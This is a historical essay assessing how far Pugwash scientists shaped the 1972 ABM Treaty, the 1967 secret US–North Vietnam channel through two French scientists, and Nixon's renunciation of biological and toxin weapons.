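In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, the physicist Andrei Sakharov sent the Soviet leadership a nine-page letter, with two technical appendices, advising them to accept an American proposal for a moratorium on missile defences. He thought that a new race in defensive and offensive weapons would undermine mutual deterrence, according to *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*, part of the American Institute of Physics' history of Sakharov. Sakharov had done more than anyone to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but he worked at a closed weapons laboratory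 and took no part in the scientists' talks with the Americans.

Sakharov's widow, Elena Bonner, recalled that he would have made an exception for a defence able to stop one or several missiles fired by an outlaw regime (Bonner (1999), in *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense*). He also asked permission to publish an article on missile defence in a Soviet newspaper, hoping it would help Western scientists to "curb their 'hawks'". The leaders told him the manuscript was unsuitable.

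Scientists at the laboratory could read Western journals, including the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so Sakharov did not need to meet Americans to learn their arguments. His letter weakens the case for Pugwash's influence, because in it he put the argument against ABMs to the Soviet leadership without help from the conferences.

But by 1967 Sakharov was poorly placed to persuade the leadership. In February he had written to Brezhnev, the party's general secretary, in defence of four arrested dissidents. sakharov.space's *The Turning Point* recounts that he soon lost one of his posts and half his salary. When he telephoned Brezhnev later that year about pollution in Lake Baikal, Brezhnev avoided the subject. In 1968 Sakharov repeated his call for a moratorium in an essay that appeared abroad, and the authorities barred him from secret work. Millionshchikov, a trusted vice-president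 of the Academy of Sciences, could have made the same argument to the leaders with a much better chance of being heard.

Moscow agreed to negotiate in June 1968, less than a year after the letter. Bonner, who had good reason to credit her husband, wrote that no evidence had emerged of his essay being instrumental in the decision.

### From talks to treaty

Johnson announced the coming negotiations on 1 July 1968. A planned summit fell through after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August. The new Nixon administration then spent months reviewing its policy. In the spring of 1969 Dobrynin told Thompson that he had become less optimistic about an agreement. The delay, and American charges that the Soviet Union was building for a first strike, had caused great suspicion in Moscow.

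The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The Soviet negotiators proposed extensive limits on ABMs and said that missile defences could be destabilising, a claim Shchukin and Blagonravov had disputed in Moscow two years earlier. For a time the Soviet side wanted to settle ABMs before offensive weapons, the reverse of what Kosygin had demanded at Glassboro.

The ABM Treaty, signed in May 1972 alongside an agreement limiting offensive missiles, prohibited both countries from building a defence of their whole territory. It allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. The treaty survived the later dispute over President Reagan's missile defence plan and ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew.

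The permission to defend a missile field resembles a 1964 suggestion by American scientists that such defences be treated separately because they protect a country's ability to retaliate. A simpler explanation is that each government kept the system it already had or was building, the Soviet one around Moscow and the American one around missile fields. The ban on defending a whole country is closer to the scientists' main argument, but a government that no longer expected such a defence to work could have accepted the ban without caring about stability.

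### Could the scientists reach the leadership?

A small group made up of Brezhnev, Kosygin and the members of an arms control commission decided Soviet policy on ABMs. Evangelista argues that the Pugwash scientists could reach them through personal connections and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, was close to the leadership and knew the scientists involved. He was to give the participants lunch on the last day of the December 1967 meeting in Moscow, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences record of the meeting.

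Keldysh is also the clearest known case of a senior scientist urging deterrence on the leadership. At an important meeting on offensive missiles, he argued that the Soviet Union should concentrate on being able to deter an attack. This supports Evangelista's view that scientists had a voice in strategy, but the meeting was not about ABMs, and Keldysh did not need to learn about deterrence from Pugwash.

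Some information could reach Soviet leaders without a scientist pressing it on them. The leaders learned that the Soviet delegation to a 1967 conference had disagreed over ABMs, and officials listened to the Moscow discussions that December. Evangelista suggests that a KGB agent who attended Pugwash could have reported directly to the leadership. Scientists also circulated American papers through the same network. Doty's letter in the National Security Archive shows that, before the Moscow meeting, he sent Millionshchikov copies of an article by Gilpatric, a former American deputy defence secretary, and asked him to distribute them to his colleagues.

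None of this establishes what the scientists told the leaders. There is very little evidence that any of them appealed directly to Brezhnev or Kosygin over ABMs. Soviet secrecy may explain the gap, since few records are available of the advice leaders received on arms control.

At the Moscow meeting at the end of December 1967, Millionshchikov said that it was too early to recommend even a list of questions about ABM limits to his government. The meeting came too late to explain why Soviet diplomats had softened their position earlier that year. If Millionshchikov meant what he said, he had not been pressing the leaders to accept such limits, and any advice from him that changed the government's mind would have come after the meeting. It would also have come before June 1968 if it helped to bring about the talks, or before November 1969 if it shaped the opening position. But he may have been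 more cautious in front of the Americans and the silent officials than he was with his own superiors.

Evangelista also relies on statements by Soviet officials, who began to use the stability argument in public and in private talks with Americans. Someone had certainly explained the argument to them by then, but it appealed to Washington, so their use of it does not show that they believed it or had learned it from their own scientists.

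### Other reasons for the Soviet decision

The most serious rival explanation is that Soviet missile defences did not work well. In March 1967 American officials told their NATO allies that the Galosh, the interceptor the Soviet Union was deploying around Moscow, was less advanced than its American counterpart. The programme's uneven pace suggested to them that it had made a false start, run into technical difficulties and gone back to research (*NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967)).

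If all the leaders' technical advisers had given up on ABMs by the time of SALT, the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty, and its leaders would have signed whether or not they thought missile defences were destabilising. If some advisers still expected ABMs to work, the leaders needed a reason to give them up, and the stability argument provided one. Evangelista believes that considerable optimism about ABMs remained. The available evidence does not show which account is right, and the two seem about equally likely.

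Technical failure alone does not explain why Moscow wanted a treaty, because a government that has lost faith in a weapon can stop building it without one. But a treaty would also restrain the Americans, who had the better technology. A Soviet leader could want that because American interceptors might stop Soviet missiles, without accepting the stranger part of the scientists' case, that Soviet interceptors were dangerous too.

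Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an agreement with Washington, and Evangelista accepts that this was an important motive. It is not enough by itself, because leaders with high hopes for missile defence would probably have looked for an agreement on something else. Combined with pessimism about the technology, however, it is a strong explanation. The leaders could then have given up ABMs with little loss in return for a diplomatic success, and no scientist would have had to persuade them that defences were destabilising.

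The growth of Soviet missile forces helps to explain the timing. On the day of Johnson's announcement in 1968, the American broadcaster Bill Downs told his listeners that the Soviet general staff would never have approved the talks without that growth (Downs (1968), in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*). He was guessing from outside, but his point is sound, because by the end of the decade a ban on defences no longer meant facing a much larger American force, as it had in 1964.

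Soviet military planning also shifted over the 1960s, from striking first in a crisis towards making sure that the country could retaliate. This made the argument against ABMs easier to accept, since a country that relies on retaliation has reason to fear the other side's defences. Scientists may have contributed to the shift, but much of the impetus came from the armed forces.

The leaders could also have learned the argument from American officials. *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler's account of how arms control ideas spread, gives more weight to this route. Wilson and McNamara both put versions of the argument to Kosygin in the first half of 1967. These conversations can be dated, and Kosygin helped make the decision. There is no evidence as strong for the scientists' influence. Their talks began three years earlier, so Kosygin may have heard the argument from his own side first, but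 no known record shows that he did.

American officials, however, had trouble getting the Soviets to believe them. Six weeks after Glassboro, Thompson was still trying to convince Dobrynin that Washington wanted to limit offensive weapons as well as defences. A Soviet academician could have explained the American position without arousing the same suspicion. The scientists also kept talking when officials had few contacts. According to the State Department's history of the period, relations deteriorated during 1965, and the Soviets came close to freezing them for much of the next two years.

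Cost mattered less in Kosygin's statements than one might expect. The NATO briefing assumed that the Soviet Union knew from experience how expensive ABMs were. But Kosygin told the British that money saved on ABMs could go into offensive weapons, and at Glassboro he objected to comparing the prices of weapons. He may have been bargaining, and the expense probably made limits more attractive to his colleagues. Even so, cost explains a decision to build fewer interceptors better than it explains a decision to sign a treaty.

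### How much credit do the scientists deserve?

Kubbig makes the largest claim for Pugwash and SADS. He concludes that they led the Soviet Union to adopt an approach to arms control that had been alien to it, and that the Americans brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position" on ABMs. He thinks they succeeded because they raised the subject at the right moment, built lasting networks and looked for common interests. He also finds that the scientists needed smaller groups, not just the large conferences, to be effective. His *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg* (1998) repeats the verdict.

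Kubbig's more modest claim, that the scientists helped to lay the intellectual foundations of the 1972 agreements, is easier to accept. When SALT began, several senior Soviet scientists had spent years discussing with Americans what a stable balance might look like, and could explain the idea in Moscow. But the records of the scientists' discussions cannot show what the Soviet leaders thought or why, which is the evidence his claim about the leadership requires.

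There is fairly strong evidence that the talks changed scientists' minds, at least Millionshchikov's, but the evidence that the scientists then changed their government's policy is weak. If the two accounts of Soviet technical opinion are equally likely, the chance that the stability argument changed the decision is at most one half, because it made no difference if the advisers had all given up on ABMs. The chance that the scientists deserve the credit is lower still, because their advice may never have reached the leaders, or American officials might have persuaded the leaders anyway.

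Events after 1972 also suggest that Soviet leaders had not accepted the whole theory. The American scientists had argued that limits on defences would remove an important reason to build more warheads, yet the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly. Soviet leaders may have had other reasons for the build-up, but they seem to have accepted this particular limit because it suited them. The scientists may well have made the limit easier to accept or brought it about sooner. It is harder to believe that the Soviet Union would have insisted on a nationwide missile defence without them.

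Soviet documents could change this assessment. For Glassboro alone, the Office of the Historian lists presidential files, State Department records and several memoirs, including Dobrynin's. Nothing similar is available for the Soviet decision on ABMs. The most useful documents would be the reports Millionshchikov and Artsimovich made after meeting the Americans. If those reports recommended limits on ABMs to the leadership before November 1969, they would establish the third link.

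To test the fourth link, historians would need the arms control commission's papers and the drafts of the instructions for the first SALT session, which might show whose arguments the leaders cited when they chose their position. They would also need the technical assessments of the Moscow system from the same years. If these were all deeply pessimistic, the leaders had little to give up, and the scientists' advice was probably unnecessary. If the engineers were still promising a working defence and the leaders overruled them on grounds of stability, Evangelista would have the evidence he now lacks.

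## What did the Pugwash channel to Hanoi achieve in 1967?

Between June and October 1967, two French scientists passed messages between the United States and North Vietnam, which were at war and had no diplomatic relations. The Johnson administration code-named this Pugwash contact PENNSYLVANIA. It did not lead to negotiations, but it produced an offer to stop bombing North Vietnam that President Johnson later made in public. Historians can read what one government's leaders said about the contact while it was going on.

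### Why two French scientists went to Hanoi

The United States and North Vietnam could not agree on what had to happen before they talked. North Vietnam demanded that the Americans first stop bombing it, without conditions. According to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, the United States was willing to talk without conditions, or to stop bombing in return for some military restraint, but not to stop bombing simply to get talks.

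In June 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the State Department on Vietnam, attended a Pugwash meeting in Paris. Afterwards Herbert Marcovitch, a French biologist, and Raymond Aubrac, an official of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, offered to act as go-betweens. Aubrac was an old friend of the North Vietnamese president, Ho Chi Minh, who had stayed at his house near Paris in 1946.

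An American official could not have made the trip, and even a well-connected Frenchman needed his government's goodwill. In January President Charles de Gaulle had stopped a similar mission by Jean Sainteny, a former colonial administrator whom Hanoi trusted, mainly because he doubted that Johnson wanted peace. De Gaulle still had doubts that summer, but he discreetly approved of the scientists' attempt.

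Kissinger passed the proposal to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, with a copy to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. McNamara was losing faith in the bombing and took up the idea eagerly. Brigham recounts in *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam* that Johnson first dismissed it as another blind alley, then agreed on condition that nothing McNamara did would embarrass the United States.

Marcovitch and Aubrac arrived in Hanoi on 24 July. Ho's part was largely ceremonial, and the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, discussed the terms with them. He said that North Vietnam could not negotiate while it was being bombed but could begin talks as soon as the bombing stopped. He added that the Americans would not have to announce the halt, which would have spared Johnson some political trouble at home.

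Accounts differ on what the Frenchmen told Dong about the American position. In Brigham's version, the United States would stop bombing if Hanoi privately promised to stop moving troops into key areas of the South. An official memorandum from August, in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V, Vietnam 1967*, reports an easier condition, that Hanoi keep its supplies to the South at their existing level. Its author warned that Hanoi might take such conversations as a sign that Washington was changing its policy, or discount them because no American official had taken part.

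### The offer and the air raids

Washington then changed its policy. In a message that Johnson approved, the United States offered to stop the bombing "if this will lead promptly to productive discussions". It would assume that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt during the discussions, but it no longer asked for an advance promise of restraint. Because a complete halt would make it hard to keep the talks secret, the United States also suggested that it might only reduce the bombing at first.

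Officials chose the message's wording carefully. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, wanted "discussions" instead of "negotiations" throughout, in case Hanoi read something into the difference. Kissinger gave the message to Marcovitch and Aubrac in Paris on 17 and 18 August. The two men thought "if" was too conditional alongside the phrase about not taking advantage, and suggested an alternative that Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that". The State Department agreed to the change, according to the Office of the Historian.

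The diplomacy and the bombing then went in opposite directions.

| Date in 1967 | The exchange | The bombing |
|---|---|---|
| 17–18 August | Kissinger hands over the offer, and the Frenchmen apply for visas | Johnson approves heavier raids |
| 20–23 August | Hanoi refuses the visas, and the Frenchmen apply again | American aircraft attack for four days and hit Hanoi harder than ever before |
| 24–25 August | The Frenchmen give the offer to Hanoi's representative in Paris | Raids near Hanoi stop, at first for ten days |
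| 31 August | Hanoi refuses the visas again | The pause near Hanoi continues |

On the day Marcovitch and Aubrac had planned to leave for Hanoi, American aircraft flew more than 200 sorties against North Vietnam, a record for the war. The official explanation was that bad weather had delayed raids planned for earlier in the month. Brigham suggests that Johnson also wanted to hit as many targets as possible before a pause. Johnson approved one target on the ground that he would not want to attack it later if talks began.

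Johnson had a recent example of the danger. In December 1966 Polish diplomats had arranged for American and North Vietnamese representatives to meet in Warsaw, but the plan collapsed after American aircraft bombed the Hanoi area. The Poles blamed the raids for the collapse.

Washington had a plan in case the Frenchmen were refused visas. Cooper (1967), in *Memorandum for the Record*, noted on 22 August that they should then deliver the offer to Mai Van Bo, Hanoi's representative in Paris. The Norwegian ambassador to China would take the same message to Hanoi separately, so the Americans were not relying on Pugwash alone. Kissinger also asked the Frenchmen to pass on orally that recent attacks on North Vietnam's dikes had been accidental and that Washington could send someone to explain the offer secretly in Vientiane, Moscow or Paris.

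### Hanoi's answer and the argument in Washington

Hanoi rejected the offer because it saw the assumption that it would not take advantage of a bombing halt as a condition. When the Americans asked whether Hanoi understood the assumption, the North Vietnamese apparently took the question as a demand for a promise. Bo kept seeing the Frenchmen, but Hanoi did not allow him to talk to an American official during the bombing, and he never met Kissinger.

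On 26 September Johnson and his advisers discussed whether to continue. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach called Hanoi's latest message "more plaintive than negative". He thought talks were unlikely, but he knew of no better channel and believed the United States gave up little by keeping bombers away from Hanoi. McNamara thought heavier bombing would harm the exchange. CIA director Richard Helms doubted that sparing one area would affect the chance of talks. Johnson said, "I think they are playing us for suckers," and complained that the pause was giving Hanoi time to rebuild.

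That day Walt Rostow, now Johnson's national security adviser, sent him a draft speech on the American negotiating position. Katzenbach wanted to delay the speech until Bo had answered Kissinger, or at least to leave out any formula for negotiations. The Americans expected Bo's answer on 30 September. Johnson gave the speech in San Antonio, Texas, on 29 September and included the August offer almost word for word.

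The San Antonio formula was therefore a secret offer that Hanoi had already rejected. Johnson probably made it public mainly to influence opinion at home. McNamara had told him three days earlier that he had to show Americans he was willing to "walk that last mile" for peace.

By October, Rusk was calling the exchange a "one way conversation" in another discussion with the president, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*. He thought the American proposal had been "almost too reasonable". Helms expected the channel to get information to Hanoi but nothing more.

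In *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, Kissinger describes a conversation with the "very distraught" Frenchmen at an airport on 20 October. Kissinger deliberately stressed how impatient Washington had become. Aubrac thought this unfair to Hanoi, which no longer insisted on a public declaration that the bombing would stop and had not mentioned American troops leaving the South in its latest message. Aubrac wondered whether he should have seen Bo alone, but Kissinger replied that Bo was a professional acting under instructions. Bo then refused to see them, and the exchange ended.

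### Did the exchange lead to the Paris talks?

McNamara later credited the channel with laying the foundation for the talks between the United States and North Vietnam that opened in Paris in May 1968. But in October 1967 he told Johnson that Hanoi had made no proposal to discuss a settlement, and that he expected nothing from the channel in the next two weeks. He did want to use it if Johnson decided on a longer pause in the bombing.

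What happened to the San Antonio formula partly supports McNamara's claim. That winter American officials continued discussing, through Romanian and Italian diplomats, how to stop the bombing and start talks. At the end of February 1968 an Italian go-between, Giovanni D'Orlandi, warned Hanoi's ambassador in Prague that new attacks on cities would wreck any talks. The ambassador replied that, in his personal view, nothing of the kind could happen once the two sides met. The Pentagon Papers historians thought Hanoi probably believed by then that it had agreed to prompt and productive talks and had gone part of the way towards agreeing not to take advantage of a bombing halt.

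The "no advantage" idea also remained in use after the Paris talks began. Johnson stopped all bombing of North Vietnam on 31 October 1968 on the understanding that Hanoi would respect the demilitarised zone between North and South and would not attack the South's cities. Kissinger had raised the situation along that zone with Marcovitch and Aubrac a year earlier.

But the formula did not bring the two sides to Paris. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Johnson was facing a serious challenge from opponents of the war in his own party. On 31 March he sharply limited the bombing of the North and announced that he would not run for re-election, and three days later Hanoi agreed to direct discussions. Johnson had not waited for the assurance that his formula required, and Hanoi agreed to meet while some of the bombing continued,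 so each gave way on the point that had divided them in the exchange through the Frenchmen.

McNamara's claim is therefore reasonable about some of the terms the two sides later discussed, but not about their decision to talk. The Pentagon Papers historians were harsher, concluding that the exchange achieved little beyond clarifying what "no advantage" meant, and that even this clarity was lost when the Americans later reworded their position.

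Brigham goes further, arguing that the August raids destroyed a real chance of peace and helped opponents of negotiation in Hanoi. The raids made the offer look insincere, and they may be why Hanoi refused the visas. But they did not end the exchange, which was most intense afterwards, in September and October. Hanoi was also preparing the Tet Offensive by then. In a captured document that an American reporter obtained in mid-1967, the North Vietnamese party leader, Le Duan, told fighters in the South not to depend on negotiations. The raids may have delayed the first direct talks, but they are unlikely to have prevented a settlement. Few of the North Vietnamese records that could resolve the question are open.

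### How this differed from arms control

Marcovitch and Aubrac carried an offer that American officials had written, and they changed a few words of it. Its content had nothing to do with their scientific knowledge, whereas in the disputes over nuclear tests and missile defence, scientists tried to influence governments with their own ideas. Pugwash mattered because it had brought Kissinger into contact with people who could get to Hanoi.

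The four links therefore apply differently. The idea began with a government, and the Frenchmen did not have to persuade any North Vietnamese scientists. The evidence that the messages reached the leaders is much better than in the missile defence case. Dong stated his terms to the Frenchmen in person, and Johnson argued about the channel with his closest advisers.

The exchange may have changed Washington's position, but it did not persuade Hanoi to accept the offer. The American position had stayed essentially the same since February, and the new offer came within a month of Dong's conversation with the Frenchmen. But Hanoi's ambassador in Beijing had already told his Norwegian colleague in June that a bombing halt was the only condition for talks, and McNamara had his own reasons to want negotiations. Washington might well have made a similar offer through the Norwegians even if Marcovitch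 and Aubrac had never gone to Hanoi.

Private go-betweens could still do things that American diplomats could not. Bo could meet two Frenchmen at a time when he could not meet an American official. Johnson could try out new terms without telling his allies in Saigon, and could have disowned the messengers if the story had leaked.

The scientists were also careful. The Pentagon Papers historians compared five channels to Hanoi that Washington used in 1967 and early 1968. They thought the Romanians missed important distinctions, such as the one between talks and negotiations, and that press leaks and domestic politics made the Swedish channel less useful. They praised the accuracy of the Paris exchange, even though both Frenchmen plainly wanted the bombing to stop. But they thought the most reliable reports probably came from the Norwegian ambassador in Beijing, so an experienced diplomat from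 a third country could carry messages at least as well as a scientist.

Marcovitch and Aubrac had no control over the governments they were trying to bring together. Hanoi could keep them out by refusing visas, and American raids made their message less believable.

The Frenchmen's eagerness was another risk. In September they wanted to tell Bo that if Kissinger left Paris without an answer, they would conclude that Hanoi did not want negotiations. In *Telegram from the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, Rusk worried that Bo would take this as an American ultimatum, even if they presented it as their personal opinion. Kissinger promised to prevent it. He was also careful about what he let them see, because they planned to report to de Gaulle's office if new raids on Hanoi ended their usefulness.

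## What part did scientists play in giving up biological weapons?

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses and other living organisms to cause disease. Early in 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans both, followed in 1972.

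Biologists worked in two ways to get governments to give up biological weapons. Some met foreign colleagues through Pugwash and tried out ways of inspecting laboratories. Others campaigned in Washington, above all Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger. Meselson was also active in Pugwash, so we can't always tell which kind of work had an effect, but the evidence for his influence in Washington is much stronger.

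### From the 1959 conference to a study group

Cyrus Eaton paid for a 26-person conference on biological and chemical warfare at Pugwash in August 1959. Robinson (1998), in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*, calls it the first Cold War meeting at which scientists from East and West with relevant expertise discussed these weapons. Robinson, a British chemist, writes as an insider who took part in most of the later work. Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist at the World Health Organization, helped plan the conference and led Pugwash's work on the subject for decades.

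Mikhail Dubinin, a Soviet chemist long associated with his country's preparations for chemical war, openly told the meeting how little of a new kind of nerve agent on the skin would kill a person. Western governments still kept even the identity of these chemicals secret, and the US Army did not publish its own estimates of the lethal dose for another twenty years.

In its final statement, which Thibault, Lwoff and colleagues (1959) published in *Nature*, the conference urged every country to join the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and the United States had not joined it. The conference also called for an end to official secrecy in microbiology and related research. It was pessimistic about inspection, which it considered "incomparably more difficult" for these weapons than for atomic ones.

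Pugwash did little more on the subject until its Dubrovnik conference of September 1963. Two Czechoslovak scientists, Ivan Málek and Karel Raška, argued there that biological weapons were easier to obtain than nuclear ones and extremely hard to defend against, and they called for disarmament talks. Málek, Kaplan, Meselson and a few others discussed the subject on the beach. The group included Herbert Marcovich (also spelled Marcovitch), who later carried messages to Hanoi. Meselson had just visited the Paris headquarters of an agency that inspected laboratories in Western Europe, and the group proposed a trial of similar inspections in a few Western, Eastern and neutral countries.

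A year later Pugwash set up a study group on biological warfare. One reason, Robinson suggests, was that physicists dominated discussions of arms control and tended to treat every weapon like a nuclear one. In 1962 a Pugwash working group had concluded that the procedures planned for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for biological and chemical weapons. Between 1964 and 1969 the study group held seven meetings, which 64 people from 16 countries attended.

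### What the trial inspections found

The study group had too little money for research of its own, so it partnered with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which opened in July 1966 with funding from the Swedish parliament. Pugwash had advised the Swedish government on the institute's design and helped recruit its staff. SIPRI took over the group's inspection project, and by 1970 so many members were working with SIPRI that the group stopped meeting.

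Pugwash's own trial had covered four laboratories, in Stockholm, Copenhagen, Vienna and Prague. SIPRI ran a larger one in 1968 and early 1969, which it describes in the last volume of *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1975). It approached 22 laboratories and factories that did no secret work, and 14 of them, in nine European countries, agreed to take part. SIPRI wanted to learn whether inspectors could tell if such a place was making biological weapons in militarily useful amounts. It set the threshold at 10 kilograms of microbial paste or spores, which it thought enough to attack a few square kilometres.

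Before a visit, the laboratory received a questionnaire about its buildings, equipment and staff, the microbes it grew and its workers' vaccinations. A vaccination against a rare disease could suggest that someone was working with the microbe that causes it. Two scientists and the project's secretary then usually spent a day or two at the laboratory, where they went through the questionnaire with the director, toured the building and talked to the staff. SIPRI wanted managers to display their answers publicly, so that employees who spotted a wrong answer could tell the inspectors.

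The visits went more smoothly than one might have expected. No participating laboratory refused to show the inspectors anything they thought relevant. Companies worried about trade secrets, but an experienced inspector needed to see only a few critical things, not the whole process. The project cost SIPRI about $11,000, and one large Western manufacturer spent almost as much on a single visit.

But it was an easy test. SIPRI had chosen laboratories where it had personal contacts. Because inspectors needed visas, the laboratories knew their names and the date of the visit weeks or months ahead. As far as anyone knew, none of the laboratories was hiding anything. A proper test would have had one team secretly prepare to produce a weapon in a laboratory and another team try to detect this. SIPRI estimated that this would cost $100,000 and gave up the idea.

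Instead, it asked 77 scientists connected with the project how likely an inspection was to uncover secret production. The 51 who gave a figure put the chance, on average, at about one in two. Those who had not taken part in the visits gave answers about 20 per cent lower. The figure is an educated guess about a system that did not exist, because the question assumed that the same team had already inspected the laboratory five times, had full records and arrived without warning. These conditions were much better than those in the trial.

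Even so, a one-in-two chance of being caught might deter a government from cheating. If each visit had an independent 0.5 chance of catching a cheat, two visits would have a 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 chance. But the visits would not be independent, because concealment that worked once would probably work again.

SIPRI suggested choosing laboratories for surprise visits by rolling a die for each one twice a year. Inspectors would visit the riskiest laboratories on a roll of one to five, which works out to about every seven months on average. They would visit the least risky on only one number, or about once every three years.

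SIPRI later decided that its 10-kilogram threshold was far too low, because it reckoned that a medium-sized advanced country would want to be able to produce enough for 100 attacks within a year, which would be harder to hide. It concluded that substantial verification was possible if inspectors had free access, good records, and either short-notice visits or colleagues living on site. This was useful evidence against the view that verification was technically hopeless, but the trial covered only openly declared laboratories, and a government that meant to cheat could work elsewhere.

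### Meselson in Washington

Meselson took up the subject of biological weapons in the summer of 1963, while working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a few weeks before the conversations in Dubrovnik. Paul Doty, his Harvard colleague and a veteran of the talks with Soviet scientists, had suggested the job. Meselson was therefore already interested in the subject when Pugwash gave him foreign colleagues to work with.

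Later in the 1960s he helped gather signatures from more than 5,000 scientists for a petition to President Johnson. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) describes the signers as opposing any future development of biological warfare. Johnson left office without renouncing the weapons, but the petition showed that opposition was widespread among scientists.

In May 1967, a month before the Paris meeting that led to the Hanoi channel, Kissinger attended a Pugwash workshop on European security in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia, where the biological warfare study group was also meeting. According to Robinson, Meselson first introduced Kissinger there to serious thinking about the control of biological weapons. Robinson treats this as an achievement of the study group, but the two men taught at the same university and could easily have talked there.

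By 1969 Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser, and Nixon asked him to look into biological weapons. The Nixon Foundation recounts that Kissinger and Meselson began discussing the question after running into each other at an airport. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists several papers that Meselson wrote for Kissinger.

Meselson also briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a closed session on 30 April 1969. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he argued that the United States was so powerful that its policy might decide whether other countries took up these weapons. According to a *Bibliography* of his work, he and Robinson wrote a paper on behalf of the Pugwash study group in May for a group of United Nations experts. In September he privately circulated another paper, on the United States and the Geneva Protocol.

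Nixon's announcement that November left unclear whether it covered toxins. A toxin cannot reproduce or spread from person to person, so in use it resembles a chemical weapon. But making it may require growing bacteria, so a toxin factory can look much like a germ weapons factory. If the army had kept toxins, other countries would have had reason to doubt that it had given up germ weapons.

Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* overstates Meselson's role when it introduces an interview with him by claiming that Nixon ended military research on toxins "because of one man". Nixon also had advice from his own departments. But Meselson probably had more influence here than in November, because the question was narrower and more technical, and a biologist with access to Kissinger could explain why the distinction between germs and toxins was hard to maintain.

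### Nixon's other reasons

Nixon's decision followed a six-month National Security Council review involving every relevant government agency. The review found that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Nixon emphasised that their effects could be unpredictable and impossible to control. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a commander could not easily rely on a weapon that took days to work and depended on the wind.

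*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out, however, that secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a large scale. It suggests that officials feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. By renouncing them, Nixon could give the misleading impression that they were not worth having.

These two explanations fit together. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little from a second weapon of mass destruction and loses a good deal if countries without nuclear warheads can afford one, so it has a selfish reason to discourage everyone from developing biological weapons. Meselson made a similar argument about the American example, so it is hard to tell whether he gave officials the idea or only supported what they already believed.

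An accident in Utah had also damaged the reputation of the whole programme. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground, and the evidence pointed to nerve gas. The incident helped draw the attention of Congress and the press to chemical and biological weapons. This helps explain why Nixon faced pressure, but it is a weaker explanation for his decision to give up biological weapons and keep a chemical arsenal, because nerve gas is a chemical weapon.

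The United States faced heavy criticism at home and abroad for using herbicides and tear gas in the Vietnam War. Renouncing biological weapons was a way to answer some of this criticism without giving up anything the army was using there.

Meselson's campaign did not need the second of the four links, because he had no Soviet scientists to persuade. There is good evidence that his arguments reached the leadership, but it is less clear whether they changed the decision. Nixon's agencies had their own reasons to give up germ weapons and would probably have recommended it without him. He may well have made the decision come sooner and cover more, especially in the case of toxins.

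Meselson deserves more credit than Pugwash for the renunciation of biological weapons. Robinson asks whether the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention would have come about without contacts such as those between Meselson and Kissinger. But those contacts depended mainly on the two men's ties at Harvard and in Washington, more than on Pugwash.

### Britain's separate treaty

In 1968 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, leaving chemical weapons for later. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, told the cabinet that July that progress on chemical weapons was difficult because the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol. The British hoped that joining a treaty on biological weapons would make it harder for the United States to stay outside the protocol, and the United States eventually joined both.

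Scientists disagreed about the British approach. In October 1965 the Pugwash study group chose to work on biological weapons alone, because chemical weapons were too well established for a quick agreement. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg proposed a treaty on germ warfare in the *Washington Post* in 1966. But a Pugwash conference in 1965 argued that chemical and biological weapons formed a continuous range from tear gas to deadly germs, and that if countries began to use any of them, they might go on to use the rest. SIPRI took this view and publicly opposed a separate treaty, because it thought banning only biological weapons would seem to condone chemical warfare while the United States was practising it in Vietnam.

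Robinson, who worked at SIPRI, nevertheless thinks Pugwash can claim to have promoted the British initiative. He reports that ministers in contact with SIPRI had earlier been encouraged to go ahead and had heard about the trial inspections. SIPRI's trial had barely begun by then, so the ministers could have learned only its first results. More importantly, people connected with Pugwash argued on both sides. Pugwash helped to inform the debate, but is hard to credit with an outcome that its main research partner opposed.

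Nixon's renunciation gave the British proposal American support. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. In 1987, Pugwash listed the convention among the agreements it was proud to have contributed to.

### Why the 1972 convention has no inspections

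The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons but provides no inspectors to check that countries obey. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify, partly for technical reasons. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and the product can't be detected from a distance as an underground nuclear explosion can. A country that is cheating can also destroy its stock of microbes before inspectors arrive and later grow another from a small sample.

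SIPRI's work suggested that inspectors could partly overcome these problems. From late 1968 SIPRI sent draft chapters of its study to the delegations in Geneva, so the negotiators had a chance to know about the work. By early 1971 the governments were nevertheless deciding to leave out any serious verification.

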